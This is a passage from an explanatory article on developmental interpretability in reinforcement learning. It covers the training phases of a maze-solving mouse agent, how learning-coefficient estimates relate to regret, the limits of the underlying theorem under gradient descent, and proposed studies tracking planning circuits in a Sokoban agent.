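The phase 1 policy wastes moves because a mouse in the top row still tries to go up half the time and bumps into the wall. The phase 2 policy avoids this but still misses any cheese below the mouse or to its right. At each transition, regret fell rapidly and the coefficient rose rapidly, as the theory predicts. If training stopped in phase 2, the agent would head for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

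The phases an agent went through depended on the training conditions. When the cheese was always in the corner, the agent learned only to go to the corner. When the cheese's position was always random, the agent had no reason to favour the corner and did not pass through phases 1 and 2. Between these extremes, the researchers tried 12 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, with 14 or 15 networks for each. A higher $\gamma$ delayed phase 2, and in some combinations the agent went directly from phase 1 to phase 3.

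The delay fits the theory. Reaching the cheese in 10 steps instead of 20 raises the return by 0.20 if $\gamma$ is 0.97, but by only 0.09 if it is 0.99. A higher $\gamma$ therefore makes $\delta G$ smaller and $n^*$ larger. The effect of $\alpha$ fits less well. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of training steps before the transition from phase 1 to phase 2:

$$\text{steps} = -180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

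The formula, which comes from a regression on the observed transitions, was never wrong by more than 9.1%. According to it, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 delays the transition by about 69 steps. Yet the researchers note that a higher $\alpha$ gives the agent more incentive to leave phase 1, which by itself should make the transition earlier. A stricter test would be to measure $\delta\lambda$ and $\delta G$ first and use them to predict when each transition happens.

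In every run, the coefficient also declined gradually during phase 3, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network developing simpler representations of the same policy. If they are right, the network continues to reorganise after its behaviour has settled, which a researcher would not notice by watching only the mouse.

### What the coefficient estimates measure

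Nobody can calculate the coefficient directly for a network of this size. The researchers instead disturbed each network's parameters with a noisy form of gradient descent that keeps them near their trained values, and measured how much the regret rose on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average regret nearby} - \text{regret of the trained network}\big)$$

The constant $n\beta$ was 1,000, so the phase 1 estimate of 28.4 means that disturbing the parameters raised regret by about 0.028. In phase 3 it raised regret by about 0.33, a large loss given that the return can never exceed 1. A loss this large raises a doubt about the comparison, because a network that already performs badly has less return to lose, and its estimate may be low partly for that reason. Elliott and colleagues recognised a related problem and chose settings intended to keep the disturbed networks playing better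 than a generic policy.

### From the ideal learner to gradient descent

Elliott and colleagues' theorem for the free-energy formula requires that no possible episode return more than the best expected return from its starting situation. This condition holds in mazes and Sokoban, where actions have predictable results, as long as the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in games of chance. For example, if a win returns 1, a loss returns 0, and the best policy wins half its games, the best expected return is 0.5, but every win returns 1.

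Near a policy that is not optimal, such as those in phases 1 and 2, the theorem needs a further condition on how much the regret estimates vary, which researchers have to check case by case. The theorem also applies only around local minima of the regret, where no small change to the parameters lowers the regret. A long plateau in training doesn't prove that the network has reached a local minimum.

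The largest gap is between the idealised learner and gradient descent. The posterior can shift its weight between regions however far apart they are, whereas gradient descent moves a single network in small steps. The network may stay on a plateau because the slope there is nearly zero, regardless of which policy is more complex. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship an open problem and present their experiment as a test of qualitative predictions. The experiment supports the claim that later policies in this task are more complex, but it can't establish that the trade-off in the formula caused the transitions.

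The coefficient also reduces the whole network to one number. Its rise at the start of phase 3 indicates that something more complex has formed, but it doesn't show which layers or channels locate the cheese, or whether the network builds on its corner-seeking machinery or replaces it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect theories of training to describe mostly coarse statistics like this one. They compare such theories to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and argue that each needs the other.

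One way to connect them is to estimate a coefficient for part of a network while holding the rest fixed. Researchers have used this method to detect when attention heads in small language models take on different roles. Elliott and colleagues suggest applying it to an agent's individual layers.

### The study that is still missing

No published study appears to have tracked the parts of a single decision circuit as an agent learned from reward. Sobotka found that DreamerV3's memory circuits appear early in training, but the parameter mask used in that study does not show the order in which their parts form. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) tracks logical rules that describe agents' choices, and in one simulated task the rules settled before the agents' returns did. Like VIPER's decision trees, those rules describe an agent's behaviour rather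 than its internal circuits.

Studies of other networks show what such an analysis could add. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work on small networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The networks first memorised their training examples, then gradually developed a general circuit alongside the memorised answers, which they removed only later. Similarly, a cheese-finding agent could develop a cheese-seeking circuit during phase 2 while its corner-seeking circuit still controls the mouse.

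The Sokoban network is probably the best candidate for this kind of study, because Taufeeque and colleagues have already identified kernels that start, extend, stop and prune a route. Researchers could measure these kernels at every checkpoint and remove each type in turn. If the kernels that extend routes form before the ones that prune them, the agent should go through a period when it plans complete routes into dead ends and cannot abandon them. Extra thinking steps would not help on levels where this happens until the pruning kernels had formed.
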